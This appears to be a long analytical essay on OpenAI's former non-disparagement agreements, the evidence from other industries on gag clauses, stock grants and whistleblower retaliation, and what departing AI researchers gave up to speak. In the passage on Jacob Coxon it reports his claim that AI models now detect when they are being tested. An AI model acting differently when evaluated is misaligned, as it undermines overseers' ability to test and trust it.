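In 2024, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* presented an incomplete list of former OpenAI staff and invited anyone who was not under the criticism ban to say so, to make the silence of the rest more informative. The name comes from "warrant canaries", statements on some companies' websites that the government has never forced them to hand over customers' data. If a company later receives a secret order, it can delete the statement, and readers who notice can infer that it received one.

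At first the compilers knew of only five publicly reported releases among more than 500 possible signers, and concluded that OpenAI had probably not sent release emails to everyone. They were most alarmed about former employees who now worked on AI policy or safety evaluations, because someone who is not allowed to criticise OpenAI is poorly suited to judge it. They counted at least 12 such people in policy and six in evaluations in an early version of the post, which a comment quotes.

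The compilers soon removed four people from their examples. Chris Painter of METR, Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Safety Institute and Remco Zwetsloot of the Horizon Institute for Public Service reported that they had never signed, and Barnes had recently been released. All four had looked as though OpenAI might still be restraining them only because they hadn't yet said otherwise.

Jacob Hilton, who had been under one of the agreements and still had a financial interest in OpenAI, objected to much of the post. The post had described the agreement as forbidding any action that might harm OpenAI's finances. Hilton thought this was a wild misreading of "disparagement", and argued that the clause on interfering with business relationships was only meant to stop people from stealing those relationships. On 1 June the compilers added a note that they weren't confident he was wrong, though one of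 them still read the clause broadly.

Hilton also doubted that the ban had much effect on people in policy and evaluation jobs, since they already had reason to look neutral and several of the jobs required them to give up their equity. He still called it highly inappropriate for OpenAI to have used the agreements so widely and aggressively. Another commenter replied that even if an evaluator could truthfully swear that the agreement had never influenced her, outsiders would be unwise to believe her. That seems right, and this loss of trust is a harm even when the agreements change nobody's behaviour.

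Hilton said few releases had been reported because most people don't want to be part of a public controversy, and many don't want to criticise a former employer anyway. Some were still deciding what to say, and others worried that OpenAI could retaliate in other ways.

Kelsey Piper, who broke the original story, had better evidence. She had spoken to about half a dozen former employees before OpenAI released people, and all of them later told her they had been released. Everyone she knew of who had signed after 2019 had received the email, except people with mutual agreements. People who had signed earlier did not always receive it, but those she knew of could get released by writing to human resources. People who talk to a journalist may not be typical, but Piper had also heard from many others since, and she pointed out that OpenAI would have struggled to keep a selective release secret.

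If Piper was right, the compilers had drawn the wrong conclusion from people's silence. If all 500 people had signed and nearly all had since been released, only about 1% of those released had said so publicly. At that rate, if outsiders thought a person was 50% likely to still be bound, that person's silence should have left their estimate at about 50%.

The secrecy clause may have been one reason for the low rate. The man who asked human resources whether he could mention his own release said he might have been unusually cautious, but others with the same doubt could have kept quiet.

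The project could have worked if nearly everyone who was free had said so. One participant said that if Bob and Joe announce that OpenAI has released them, Alice's silence becomes more noticeable. This is Grossman's argument about apples, and it fails here too because speaking had a downside and Alice might never have seen the post.

A comment on *OpenAI: Fallout* suggested that people publish a dated statement that they had signed nothing they were forbidden to talk about, and promise to renew it at least once a year. A missing renewal would then stand out, because the person had promised it before she had anything to hide. But a company could write its next exit agreement to require employees to keep renewing their statements. Commenters on the earlier post noted that the US government has much less power to force people to speak than to forbid them from speaking, and doubted that the same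 limit applies to private contracts. A court could still refuse to enforce a promise to lie.

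## Evidence from other industries on gag terms, stock grants and retaliation

A list of former employees can't show how many people a penalty has silenced. Researchers can learn more when a penalty changes for some people but not others, because they can compare the two groups. The best comparisons of this kind come from outside AI. Most measure whether people reported more or less often, and few can be used to check whether the reports were true.

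### State laws against gag terms

The evidence closest to OpenAI's ban on criticism comes from three state laws. Since January 2019, California has barred companies from making a job or a raise conditional on an employee's promise to keep quiet about unlawful acts at work. A narrower New Jersey law, covering discrimination, harassment and retaliation, took effect in March 2019, and an Illinois law followed in January 2020.

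In *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2022) used about 3.7 million Glassdoor reviews to study whether employees then criticised their companies more. Glassdoor is a website where current and former staff anonymously rate employers from one to five stars. The researchers grouped confidentiality duties and criticism bans together as non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), because companies often put both in the same document.

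The researchers compared how ratings changed in industries where NDAs were more and less common, and checked whether the same difference appeared in other states. A simple before-and-after comparison would have been misleading, because the three states also passed other laws against harassment and raised their minimum wages. Those changes affected every industry, while the new limits on NDAs should have mattered most where NDAs were common. In a survey of 33,000 workers, the share who had signed one ranged from 41% in construction to 70% in professional and technical services.

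In an industry with average use of NDAs, the laws lowered ratings by about 0.16 stars, or 5%. One-star reviews became 16% more common and five-star reviews 14% less common. Reviewers wrote about 8% more on the drawbacks of their jobs and no more on the benefits. The share of reviews that mentioned harassment or bullying, only about 2%, rose by roughly a fifth. The researchers published a revised version in 2026 with slightly larger estimates, including a 6% fall in ratings, according to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026).

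The laws protected only statements about unlawful conduct, yet employees also gave lower ratings on lawful matters such as their career prospects. People may not read their contracts clause by clause, and may treat news of a partial exemption as general permission to talk. News coverage of NDAs peaked around the time the laws passed, and Sockin and colleagues estimated that this coverage accounted for 20% to 30% of the effect. Void non-compete clauses seem to work in a similar way.

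The study has two main weaknesses. First, the result could be a coincidence. The researchers ran 500 trials in which they pretended that three randomly chosen states had passed the laws, and one trial in 20 produced an even bigger fall in ratings. Second, they couldn't see when the events behind a review took place. Employers may have behaved worse after 2019, which would have made reviews more negative even if no one had become more candid.

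That second possibility seems unlikely, because a company has less reason to tolerate misconduct it can't hide. In an early draft of *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, deHaan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that after states limited NDAs, workplace safety and other conditions improved and companies filled vacancies faster.

Nobody checked whether the additional criticism on Glassdoor was true, but two changes are encouraging. People who wrote negative reviews became 23% less likely to hide their job titles, which makes it easier for readers to judge what the reviewers could have known. The gap between well-rated and badly rated employers also widened. Informative reviews would have that effect, but so could unfair reviews that happened to hit some companies harder than others.

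The Upjohn Institute reports that the fall was concentrated among companies that already had low ratings, which suggests that NDAs had been protecting bad employers. The 2022 draft, though, also found more negative reviews of companies with above-average ratings. The later analysis may be better, but the difference is a reason not to rely heavily on this result.

Ruth has much more at stake than a Glassdoor reviewer and would probably speak under her own name, so removing the penalty could change her behaviour much more, at least if her complaint were about something unlawful.

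### Reactions from investors and safety inspectors

*Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) compares companies affected by state laws that weakened NDAs about misconduct with unaffected companies. The affected companies received more press coverage, especially about legal problems and social responsibility. The articles were more negative, and share prices moved more in response to them. Investors lose money if they react to false stories, so share prices give a rough check on accuracy.

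If the new stories had been mostly gossip, investors would have had good reason to ignore them. But investors can overreact, and a false accusation can lower a share price if they expect it to lead to lawsuits or lost customers. The effect was also concentrated among large companies that the press already followed closely.

Complaints to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US regulator of workplace safety, allow a more direct check because an inspector can visit the workplace. In *Non-Disclosure Agreements, Whistleblowing, and Workplace Safety*, Cheng, Li and Yang found significantly more inspections prompted by whistleblowers in states that had restricted NDAs. Sockin and colleagues also estimated a 43% rise in inspections that followed complaints, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. Part of the rise may also have come from the pandemic, which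 gave people new safety problems to complain about.

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos studied a different cost, lost wages, in *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (2021). An employee who expects to be fired for complaining has less to lose if she can live on unemployment benefits for a while. They found that employees filed more safety complaints with OSHA when these benefits became more generous. This is useful evidence because the benefits changed how much employees could lose without changing what their contracts allowed them to say.

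More complaints would do less good if the additional ones were mostly wrong. The best evidence on this is *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025). OSHA used a cutoff rule to decide which safety violators to name in a press release, so whether a given area had one was partly luck. After a press release, tips rose by about 15% at nearby workplaces in the same industry. The additional tips led to more inspections, more detected violations and fewer injuries.

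At least some of the new tips must therefore have been accurate, but the share of accurate tips could still have fallen. Suppose inspectors used to receive 100 tips and find violations in 60 cases, and now receive 115 and find violations in 63. They detect more violations and probably prevent some injuries, but only three of the 15 additional tips were accurate, and the overall share has dropped from 60% to about 55%.

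The press releases also didn't make reporting less risky. Employees learned from them that the regulator was paying attention, and the effect was stronger when the releases mentioned OSHA's whistleblowing programme. But it was also stronger in counties that protected employees better, which suggests that people needed both a reason to report and some confidence that they could bear the consequences.

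### Who exposes fraud

A few insiders often know about a corporate fraud long before anyone else, as with a concealed safety problem. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) examined 216 alleged frauds between 1996 and 2004 at US companies with at least $750 million in assets. They read about 800 news articles on each case to identify who first revealed it.

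Employees exposed 17% of the frauds, auditors 10%, and the SEC 7%. The true figure for employees may be higher, because some journalists who seemed to uncover a fraud themselves may have had a secret tip. The researchers also counted strictly, crediting the Enron scandal to the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than to Sherron Watkins, the employee usually known as its whistleblower, because the story was already coming out when she became involved.

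In 45% of the cases that employees exposed, the whistleblower's name never became public. Of those who were named, 82% alleged that the company had fired them, pushed them into resigning or significantly changed their duties. Many told reporters something like "If I had to do it over again, I wouldn't". These are the whistleblowers' own accounts, and a company might describe the same dismissal as a response to poor work.

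Rewards seem to have led more employees to report fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a person who reports fraud against the US government can receive 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. These cases are common in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% in other industries. Successful claimants in the sample received an average of $46.7 million. The gap between industries remained after Dyck and colleagues controlled for some other differences, but hospitals and banks differ in many ways. For example, a hospital billing clerk may see fraud more easily than a bank employee.

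By contrast, the researchers found no sign that the legal protection Congress gave whistleblowers in 2002 had any effect. They had little more than two years of data from after the law passed, so this is weak evidence against such protection in general. It still suggests that a right to sue after being fired may not reassure someone who would rather keep her job.

The study can't show whether rewards also attract false accusations. To avoid counting frivolous lawsuits as frauds, the researchers left out cases that judges had dismissed and cases that settled for less than $3 million. That was a sensible way to find real frauds, but it also removed most of the people who had made mistaken accusations.

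*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) studies the effect of appeals court rulings that strengthened the financial incentives to sue under the False Claims Act in some parts of the United States. People filed more lawsuits after the rulings, and a larger share of the lawsuits ended in a settlement. That share would probably have fallen if the money had mainly attracted opportunists. However, a settlement is only rough evidence that an accusation was true, because some companies settle weak cases to avoid bad publicity.

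The SEC's reward programme received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 people, but the small share of awards is very weak evidence of how accurate the tips were. A true tip can earn nothing if the SEC lacks the staff to pursue it, already knows about the problem or imposes too small a penalty. Awards also usually come years after the tip.

The chance to win millions gives someone a motive to exaggerate, but removing a penalty doesn't, because an employee who merely keeps her own shares gains nothing by making a false claim. So if larger rewards didn't lower the quality of fraud reports, there is even less reason to fear that cancelling a ban on criticism would lower the quality of what AI employees report. The public would hear some mistaken criticism that the ban had suppressed, but employees would have no new reason to invent any.

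### Stock options and silence

A company can also discourage reports by giving its staff more to lose. *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) examines stock options, which give an employee the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. The sample was 784 shareholder lawsuits against 663 companies accused of misreporting their finances between 1996 and 2011 (Columbia Business School, 2016). The researchers compared these companies with others that hadn't been accused.

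Posner (2016), writing for the law firm Cooley, reported that during the alleged misreporting, the accused companies gave ordinary employees options worth an average of 2.49% of all their shares, compared with 1.62% at the other companies. The accused companies granted less before the alleged misreporting began and after it came out than they did during it.

Among the accused companies, those where no employee blew the whistle had granted options on 2.44% of their shares during the misreporting, 78% more than the 1.37% at companies where one did. The researchers concluded that options gave employees a reason to keep quiet.

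Suppose Ruth's 2,000 shares had been options to buy shares at $250 each. With the price at $300, she could make $50 on each. In the fraud cases that Dyck and colleagues studied, the share price fell by about 20% on average in the two days around the revelation. A similar fall would cut the price to $240, and her options would be worth nothing unless it recovered. Ordinary shares would keep 80% of their value. OpenAI's employees now hold ordinary stock, so this kind of pressure is probably weaker for them than it was for the employees in the study, at least as a share of what they own.

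The figures have other possible explanations. A company that is short of cash may pay its staff in options and also be tempted to inflate its profits, without meaning to buy anyone's silence. Or the options may have encouraged employees to take part in the misreporting. *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management* (Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western, 2019) found that companies managed their reported earnings more when ordinary employees received more of their pay in options, mostly through business decisions rather than accounting choices. A shortage of cash didn't explain that result.

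The researchers called their evidence "circumstantial" because they couldn't observe why employees stayed silent. In a published discussion of the study, the accounting researcher Richard Sloan agreed. He found the evidence intriguing but puzzling in several respects, and wanted further research to rule out other explanations.

The study also provides little evidence about accuracy. It covers only companies already accused of misreporting, so it can't show whether options discourage mistaken accusations against honest companies. They plausibly do, since a false accusation can lower the share price too.

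OpenAI's threat worked differently from a large option grant. An employee with options loses money only if her disclosure lowers the share price, and then all her colleagues lose money too. Former OpenAI employees risked losing all their vested units whatever happened to the company's value, and only the critic would have lost them. If options do keep people quiet, a threat like OpenAI's would probably do so more strongly, but studies of options can't show how much more.

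### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

Much of this evidence is indirect, because researchers inferred people's motives from totals. Beri and Baker (2026) studied individual whistleblowers in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, to help governments design a whistleblower programme for AI. They knew of only one other paper devoted to that subject, which was more theoretical. They drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries, most commonly intelligence and energy.

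Seventeen of the whistleblowers (57%) certainly suffered retaliation, and the record was unclear for another three, so the share could be as high as 67%. At least four received death threats. Speaking out damaged the careers of about half, but it helped some, including Erin Brockovich, who received $2.5 million from the settlement in her pollution case.

At least 87% of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied seemed to have a moral motive. Whistleblowers have an obvious reason to describe themselves as principled, so Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each case and considered what else the person stood to gain. Many had mixed motives. At least a third also seemed to hold a grudge, though that doesn't mean their reports were wrong.

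Financial motives played a part in 27% of cases. Only four of the 30 people used a legal process that could have paid them, so this figure doesn't show that money matters little. It also doesn't show how many people would have spoken if doing so had cost them their savings.

The sample contains only people who spoke, so it can't show who stayed silent. At least 43% of them feared retaliation but spoke anyway. Suppose 100 employees at a company know of wrongdoing and 20 report it, eight of whom say they were afraid. Those 20 reports wouldn't show how many of the other 80 employees stayed silent out of fear.

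| | Afraid, and spoke | Not afraid, and spoke | Share of speakers who were afraid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear silences many people | 8 of 80 (10%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 40% |
| Fear makes no difference | 8 of 40 (20%) | 12 of 60 (20%) | 40% |

A researcher who interviewed only the 20 speakers would hear the same answers in both cases. But if the company removed everyone's fear, 60 people would speak in the first case and still only 20 in the second. To tell the cases apart, she would have to find and interview people who kept quiet, and they are often unwilling to talk to her for the same reasons they kept quiet.

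Beri and Baker were aware of this and tried to record what was known about colleagues who hadn't spoken, but the information was too thin to publish separately. Their retaliation figure could also understate or overstate what Ruth should expect. People who foresaw the worst treatment may have stayed silent, which would make the figure too low. But a whistleblower who suffers severe retaliation makes a better news story and is more likely to be listed among notable cases, which would make it too high.

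The sample also can't show how often whistleblowers are right, even those who take great risks to speak. The lists contain successful cases, so they rarely include people whose accusations were mistaken, or accurate but ignored.

At least 77% of the whistleblowers first reported the problem while they still worked for the organisation, and half of all first reports went to someone inside it. At least 83% eventually went to an outsider. An exit agreement applies only at this last stage, so by the time an AI company asks an employee to sign one, she may already have complained to her managers several times. The agreement could stop her just when she is ready to take her complaint outside.

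### What does not carry over to AI

Fraud investigators can compare a company's accounts with its bank records, and safety inspectors can check whether a machine has the required guard. The better studies used such checks to judge whether people's reports were accurate, but many of AI employees' concerns are harder to check.

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, distinguish compliance reviews, which assess whether an AI company follows its published safety rules, from adequacy reviews, which assess whether those rules are good enough to deal with the risks. If Ruth says her company skipped a test it had promised to run, a reviewer with access to its records could check. If she says the company spends too little on safety, the reviewer could confirm the budget but would still have to decide how much is enough, and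 experts disagree about that.

Compliance can be hard to establish because, as Homewood and colleagues note, some requirements are difficult to measure and employees may censor themselves in interviews with reviewers. But they add that staff in other industries have sometimes told reviewers about problems they had kept from senior management.

Rewards are also harder to arrange. The False Claims Act and the SEC's programme pay whistleblowers a share of the money the authorities recover, so they pay nothing for a warning about a risk if the company has broken no rule. When an AI company does break a rule, the fine may be small compared with its employees' equity. California's SB 53 doesn't pay whistleblowers. Even if it gave them 30% of its maximum penalty of $1 million, Ruth would receive only $300,000 for a single violation, half the value of her vested equity. Beri and Baker recommend paying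 AI whistleblowers more than the SEC's 10% to 30%, unless fines are large enough for that share to make up for the careers whistleblowers may be giving up.

A penalty is also more likely to silence accurate critics when their claims are hard to check, because they have less reason to expect that the facts will prove them right. An accountant who has seen forged invoices has good reason to expect this. So does Ruth when she says that her company skipped a test, but she has much less reason when she says that it is taking too great a risk. Suppose she is right that a launch has a 1% chance of causing a disaster. Then 99 times out of 100 there will be no disaster, and most people will conclude that she was wrong.

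## What departing researchers gave up

If nobody can check whether Ruth is right about the launch, people may look instead at what she gave up to speak. Journalists often mention that a researcher who left an AI company "gave up" equity. Some of these researchers had already earned the equity and others hadn't, and the best known of them kept it.

### What Ruth could lose

After two years at her company, Ruth has $600,000 in vested units and $600,000 in unvested ones. If her exit papers resemble OpenAI's, she risks losing the vested units by refusing to sign. That loss would be the direct price of staying free to criticise the company.

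She loses the unvested half by leaving, whatever she says afterwards. How much this costs her depends on her next job. Suppose a new employer grants her $400,000 in equity over four years, as her old one did when it hired her. If the new equity keeps its value, $200,000 of it will vest over the next two years. Had she stayed, her remaining old units would have vested in the same period, and they are now worth $600,000 because they have tripled in value since the grant. Moving therefore costs her $400,000. Someone who joined four months ago, and whose units haven't risen in value since, might lose little more than the equity for those four months' work.

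If the company excludes Ruth from its share sales, she can't turn her vested units into cash and bears the risk that their price falls before she can sell.

A departing researcher can lose more in future pay than in equity. If Ruth gives up a $500,000 salary at an AI company for a $150,000 salary at a nonprofit, she earns $1.75 million less over five years, which is more than all her equity is worth. Outsiders seldom know this figure, because it depends on what she would have earned in jobs she didn't take.

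Ruth might also sell her vested units to judge her old company without a financial interest in it. She would receive cash for them and give up only their later growth. If the price then rose from $300 to $900, she would miss out on $1.2 million.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher. He forecast the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI describes as AI that is generally smarter than humans, and worked on policies the company could adopt to prepare for it. He left on 12 April 2024. Later that year, in the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, he said he left because he had gradually lost hope that OpenAI would handle AGI responsibly and thought it was investing far too little in learning how to control such a system.

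Under his exit papers, he would lose his equity if he didn't sign, and a clause a couple of pages later banned him from criticizing the company. He later told the Dwarkesh Podcast that some of his friends had signed on their last day without reading everything, so they may never have noticed the ban.

Kokotajlo and his wife talked for a while about whether he should sign, consulted friends and got legal advice. They found one argument for signing very powerful: OpenAI would never dare to sue him, so he could keep the equity and criticise the company anyway. He imagined that many other people had accepted this argument. He also wasn't sure that OpenAI was doing anything unusual, since he didn't know the law and thought bans on criticism might be standard.

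He refused to sign, which put the money at risk. He wrote online that he wanted to be able to criticise OpenAI in the future, but that he wasn't sure yet what he would want to say and was a bit scared of media attention. He had no particular accusation in mind and might never use the freedom he was protecting.

When another user asked about the size of the sacrifice, he replied that the equity was hard to value but probably made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. He added that they were doing fine and that nobody should worry about them. TIME put the equity at about $2 million. If both figures are right, the family's net worth was at most about $2.35 million, and losing the equity would have left them with no more than about $350,000.

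OpenAI's terms were so unusual that one reader first assumed Kokotajlo meant unvested equity, which he would have lost just by quitting. The reader later posted a correction.

Losing $2 million would probably have hurt many of Kokotajlo's colleagues more than it would have hurt him. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that his family had plenty of money after his two years at OpenAI, and that the equity made basically no difference to their well-being. He also expected superintelligent AI to transform the world, probably by the end of the decade, and asked himself what he would rather have afterward. Someone who expected to need the money for retirement in 2060 would have found it harder to give up.

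Others discussed whether Kokotajlo had made the right choice even by altruistic standards, since he might have donated much of the money. Oliver Habryka thought he had, believing that anyone under such an agreement should probably be ruled out of leadership and policy jobs in AI safety. Kokotajlo said he didn't know whether it was worth it.

Habryka also considered raising money to replace a substantial part of what Kokotajlo had lost. Another user suggested funding a lawsuit against OpenAI instead, because a court ruling against the clause would reassure every former employee, including those who never heard about the fundraising. Kokotajlo had already refused to sign by then, so the prospect of compensation can't explain his decision. But if donors regularly reimbursed people who refused, refusing would cost later departing employees less.

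### The loss he expected and the loss he bore

Kokotajlo told The Cognitive Revolution that he kept his equity, which he had expected to lose. He had thought there might be a small news story and some sympathy from people who work on AI safety. Instead there was an uproar, OpenAI's own staff objected, and the company withdrew its threat to take the equity.

OpenAI probably never took away Kokotajlo's equity, although the podcast's host said the company had restored it. His 60 days to sign a release would have ended on 11 June 2024. On 18 May, 36 days after Kokotajlo left, Sam Altman promised to leave vested equity alone. This also fits the company's later statement that it had never cancelled anyone's vested units.

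Kokotajlo risked losing both his equity and any later growth in its value. It is not publicly known whether he still holds the equity, but if he does, it is probably worth much more now, since OpenAI's valuation rose by 70% between October 2025 and August 2026 alone.

He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he had been very afraid throughout, in retrospect more than he needed to be, and that he especially feared breaking the law by accident. His wife shared the decision and the risk.

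He probably also lost a large amount of unvested equity, which has attracted much less notice. If his original grant vested over the usual four years, he gave up about half of it when he quit after two. OpenAI's reversal did not return that half, because he would have lost it even if he had signed everything.

Refusing to sign the exit papers did not free him from the confidentiality duty he had accepted when he joined. He wrote that he was still not completely free to speak, although he had taken on no new obligations when he left. He could, however, discuss the exit papers, which people who signed had promised to keep secret. This may have been the most useful thing he gained, because the public learned of a practice that OpenAI's lawyers had left in place for years.

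In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo signed an open letter asking AI companies to let their employees warn the public. That August he told Fortune that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had once focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). Staffing figures can be confidential, but outsiders can count many departures from public announcements.

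By August, colleagues whom OpenAI had released from the criticism ban could have made the same remark. But by signing, they had also waived their legal claims against the company and their right to any whistleblower award, and OpenAI didn't restore those rights when it announced the release. Kokotajlo kept them because he never signed.

### Refusals that drew less attention

Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI safety researcher, may have lost more by refusing to sign than Kokotajlo did. OpenAI fired him shortly before Kokotajlo left. Kokotajlo said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that Aschenbrenner had worked there for less than a year, so none of his equity had vested. The company offered to let it vest if he signed, but he declined.

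Kokotajlo believed, from what he had heard, that Aschenbrenner did lose the equity, but neither he nor the host was certain. If he was right, OpenAI's promise not to cancel vested units did not help Aschenbrenner, who had none.

OpenAI also had a stronger legal position with Aschenbrenner than with Kokotajlo. It was offering Aschenbrenner something he didn't yet own, as an ordinary severance agreement does, whereas signing would have given Kokotajlo only what he had already earned. Kokotajlo thought this was why the company would have felt no need to back down with Aschenbrenner. Financially, the two choices were alike, since each man could have had the equity by signing and expected to go without it if he refused.

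Kokotajlo was probably not the first to refuse to sign, although the host of the Dwarkesh Podcast believed he was. Aschenbrenner's case came slightly earlier, and OpenAI's statement about people who hadn't signed suggests there were others. Cullen O'Keefe, who left OpenAI to become research director at the Institute for Law & AI, said in 2024 that he had no non-disparagement obligations to the company. Chris Painter, Geoffrey Irving and Remco Zwetsloot said they had never signed.

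None of these four statements shows that the person turned down money. OpenAI may never have asked them to sign a non-disparagement agreement, or may have asked before they had much equity to lose. But a quiet refusal leaves little evidence, so the well-known cases are probably not the only ones.

OpenAI threatened to shut an unnamed former employee out of share sales. That person may have been Kokotajlo, who also took legal advice and whose emails with OpenAI had appeared in Vox, according to the podcast's host.

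Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on aligning AI with human intentions, seems to have taken a similar risk to Kokotajlo's. On 17 May 2024, a day before Altman's promise, Leike wrote on X that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He had been at OpenAI for about three years, so he probably had a lot of vested equity. He didn't mention whether he had signed the release. If he had, OpenAI could have claimed that he broke it, and if he hadn't, he could still have lost his equity. But he was well known, and punishing him would have brought OpenAI a lot of bad publicity.

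### Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a post on X warning that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had more than 115 million views within days. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months and that employees there must stay for six before any equity vests. "I left before any of my equity vested," he told Mills.

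The headline of that article called Coxon a whistleblower who "gave up his equity to leave the company". This is true, but his case is quite different from Kokotajlo's. Coxon hadn't yet earned the equity, and he would have lost it by resigning even if he had never spoken about Anthropic again. Nobody has reported that the company offered to let him keep any of it in return for silence.

Coxon's loss is hard to estimate, partly because Mills did not report what his grant was worth. If a grant vests evenly over four years, with the first vesting date after six months, an eighth of it vests on that date. That would be $50,000 for a grant like Ruth's original $400,000. Coxon could have received the first part of his equity by working two more months, but he would have needed to stay for years to earn the rest, and he can now spend those years earning money elsewhere.

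Coxon could have stayed two more months, until November, received his first shares and then published the same post. The shares would have vested at about the time Anthropic listed on the stock market, although a lock-up might have delayed their sale. He gave them up to leave sooner and to be able to say that he had no Anthropic equity. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said.

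That statement covers only Anthropic. Coxon had previously worked at OpenAI and still held equity in it. His warning was about the whole industry, so it could reduce the value of his OpenAI holding if investors or governments took it seriously. If it mainly damaged Anthropic, a competitor, it might help OpenAI. Outsiders can't tell how much either possibility matters to him without knowing how much equity he has.

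Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about what would come next, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners or skip steps in overseeing its models. He described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which people could use to justify pressing ahead. He said that models now detect when someone is testing them, and called this a daily fact of the work.

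He wasn't accusing Anthropic of hiding a failed test or breaking its own rules, and he could explain most of his concern without revealing a secret. Confidentiality probably restrained him less than it would restrain Ruth, whose complaint depends on unpublished figures.

Coxon gained a large audience. Stanford HAI's *Regulation, Policy, Governance* lists an in-person conversation between him and Stanford political scientist Rob Reich on 9 November, close to the date when Coxon's first Anthropic equity would have vested. The invitation doesn't replace a research salary, but it may help him find other work.

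### Critics who kept their equity

Many critics keep a financial interest in the company they criticise. Andrew Ho left OpenAI after eight months because he had come to think the big AI companies were tremendously overvalued. *'I'm just stuck'* (Roytburg, 2026) reported in July that he still held about $700,000 of OpenAI equity.

OpenAI's shorter wait for vesting let people like Ho leave with some equity after eight months, but he couldn't sell it. There is no sign that OpenAI was punishing him. The company bought back shares from current and former employees the following month, but such sales can exclude people who received equity recently, as SoftBank's 2024 offer did.

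Ho's criticism works against his own interests, because if investors come to agree with him, his $700,000 will shrink before he can sell. A shareholder who could sell immediately would have much less to lose by saying the same thing.

Todor Markov's interests were more complicated because he held OpenAI equity while working for Anthropic. Mills noted that researchers who had resigned from Google over safety did so after years of work, presumably once their stock had vested. Google's parent company is publicly traded, so they could sell that stock through a broker. Sofia Liguori, who resigned from Google DeepMind in October 2026, mainly gave up her future pay and accepted some risk that Google would sue her.

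OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, so they had less choice than those who quit. Employees normally lose unvested equity in either case. But unless the three knew they could be fired for talking to outsiders, their loss was a punishment rather than a sacrifice.

Beth Barnes was paid for the OpenAI equity she sold, so she gave up only its later growth. Charities would have received most of that growth, because she had made a binding pledge to donate 80% of the equity. Holden Karnofsky disclosed that his wife, Anthropic president Daniela Amodei, had also pledged 80% of her Anthropic equity to charity, but that her pledge was not legally binding. She could still change her mind, and her wealth depends on the company until she gives the shares away.

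### The cases side by side

The last column lists interests that could still affect what each person says, including some that are not financial.

| Person | What was at stake | Lost? | Interests that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | About $2 million in vested OpenAI equity | No | The equity, unless he has sold it, and his reputation as a forecaster |
| Jan Leike | Vested OpenAI equity, probably | No, going by OpenAI's statement | Any OpenAI equity he kept |
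| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Unvested OpenAI equity, offered in return for signing | Yes, by Kokotajlo's account | Not known |
| Unnamed OpenAI leaver, 2024 | Access to share sales | Not known | His vested units |
| Jacob Coxon | Unvested Anthropic equity | Yes | OpenAI equity and a new public profile |
| Andrew Ho | The value of about $700,000 in OpenAI equity | No | The same equity, which he could not sell |
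| Sofia Liguori | Future pay at Google DeepMind | Yes | Any Google stock she kept |
| Beth Barnes | Later growth of the OpenAI equity she sold | Yes | METR's need for AI companies' cooperation |

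## Whether paying a price makes a claim more credible

If Ruth gives up $600,000 to speak about her company's safety tests, people will probably take her more seriously. The usual explanation is that she has sent a costly signal, an act that shows something about a person because a different kind of person would not find the sacrifice worthwhile.

### Spence's job applicants

The idea comes from labour economics. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, imagined an employer who can't tell good applicants from poor ones before hiring them. A good worker is worth 2 to the employer and a poor one is worth 1. Education doesn't make anyone more productive in this example, but poor workers find it harder, so an amount y of education costs them y and costs good workers half as much.

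Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else. A poor worker who gets the education ends up with 2 − y*, which is less than 1 if y* is above 1. A good worker ends up with 2 − y*/2, which is more than 1 if y* is below 2. So if y* is between 1 and 2, only good workers get the education, and the employer can tell the two groups apart. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it.

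With critics, the difference usually lies in what they gain. Losing $600,000 hurts a liar about as much as it hurts an honest person with the same savings. But suppose a sincere insider values getting her warning out at $900,000, because she thinks it could save lives, while an insincere one only wants a book deal worth $200,000. The price separates them if:

gain to the insincere speaker < price < gain to the sincere speaker

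Both would speak if it cost them $100,000, only the sincere one would at $600,000, and neither would at $1.2 million.

Spence pointed out that a signal can fail because people can't choose its size. If applicants could choose only one or three units of education, one unit would not deter the poor workers and three would deter even the good ones. OpenAI's penalty had this problem. A departing employee risked all her vested equity or none, so a sincere critic with a very large holding could not prove her sincerity by giving up a tenth of it.

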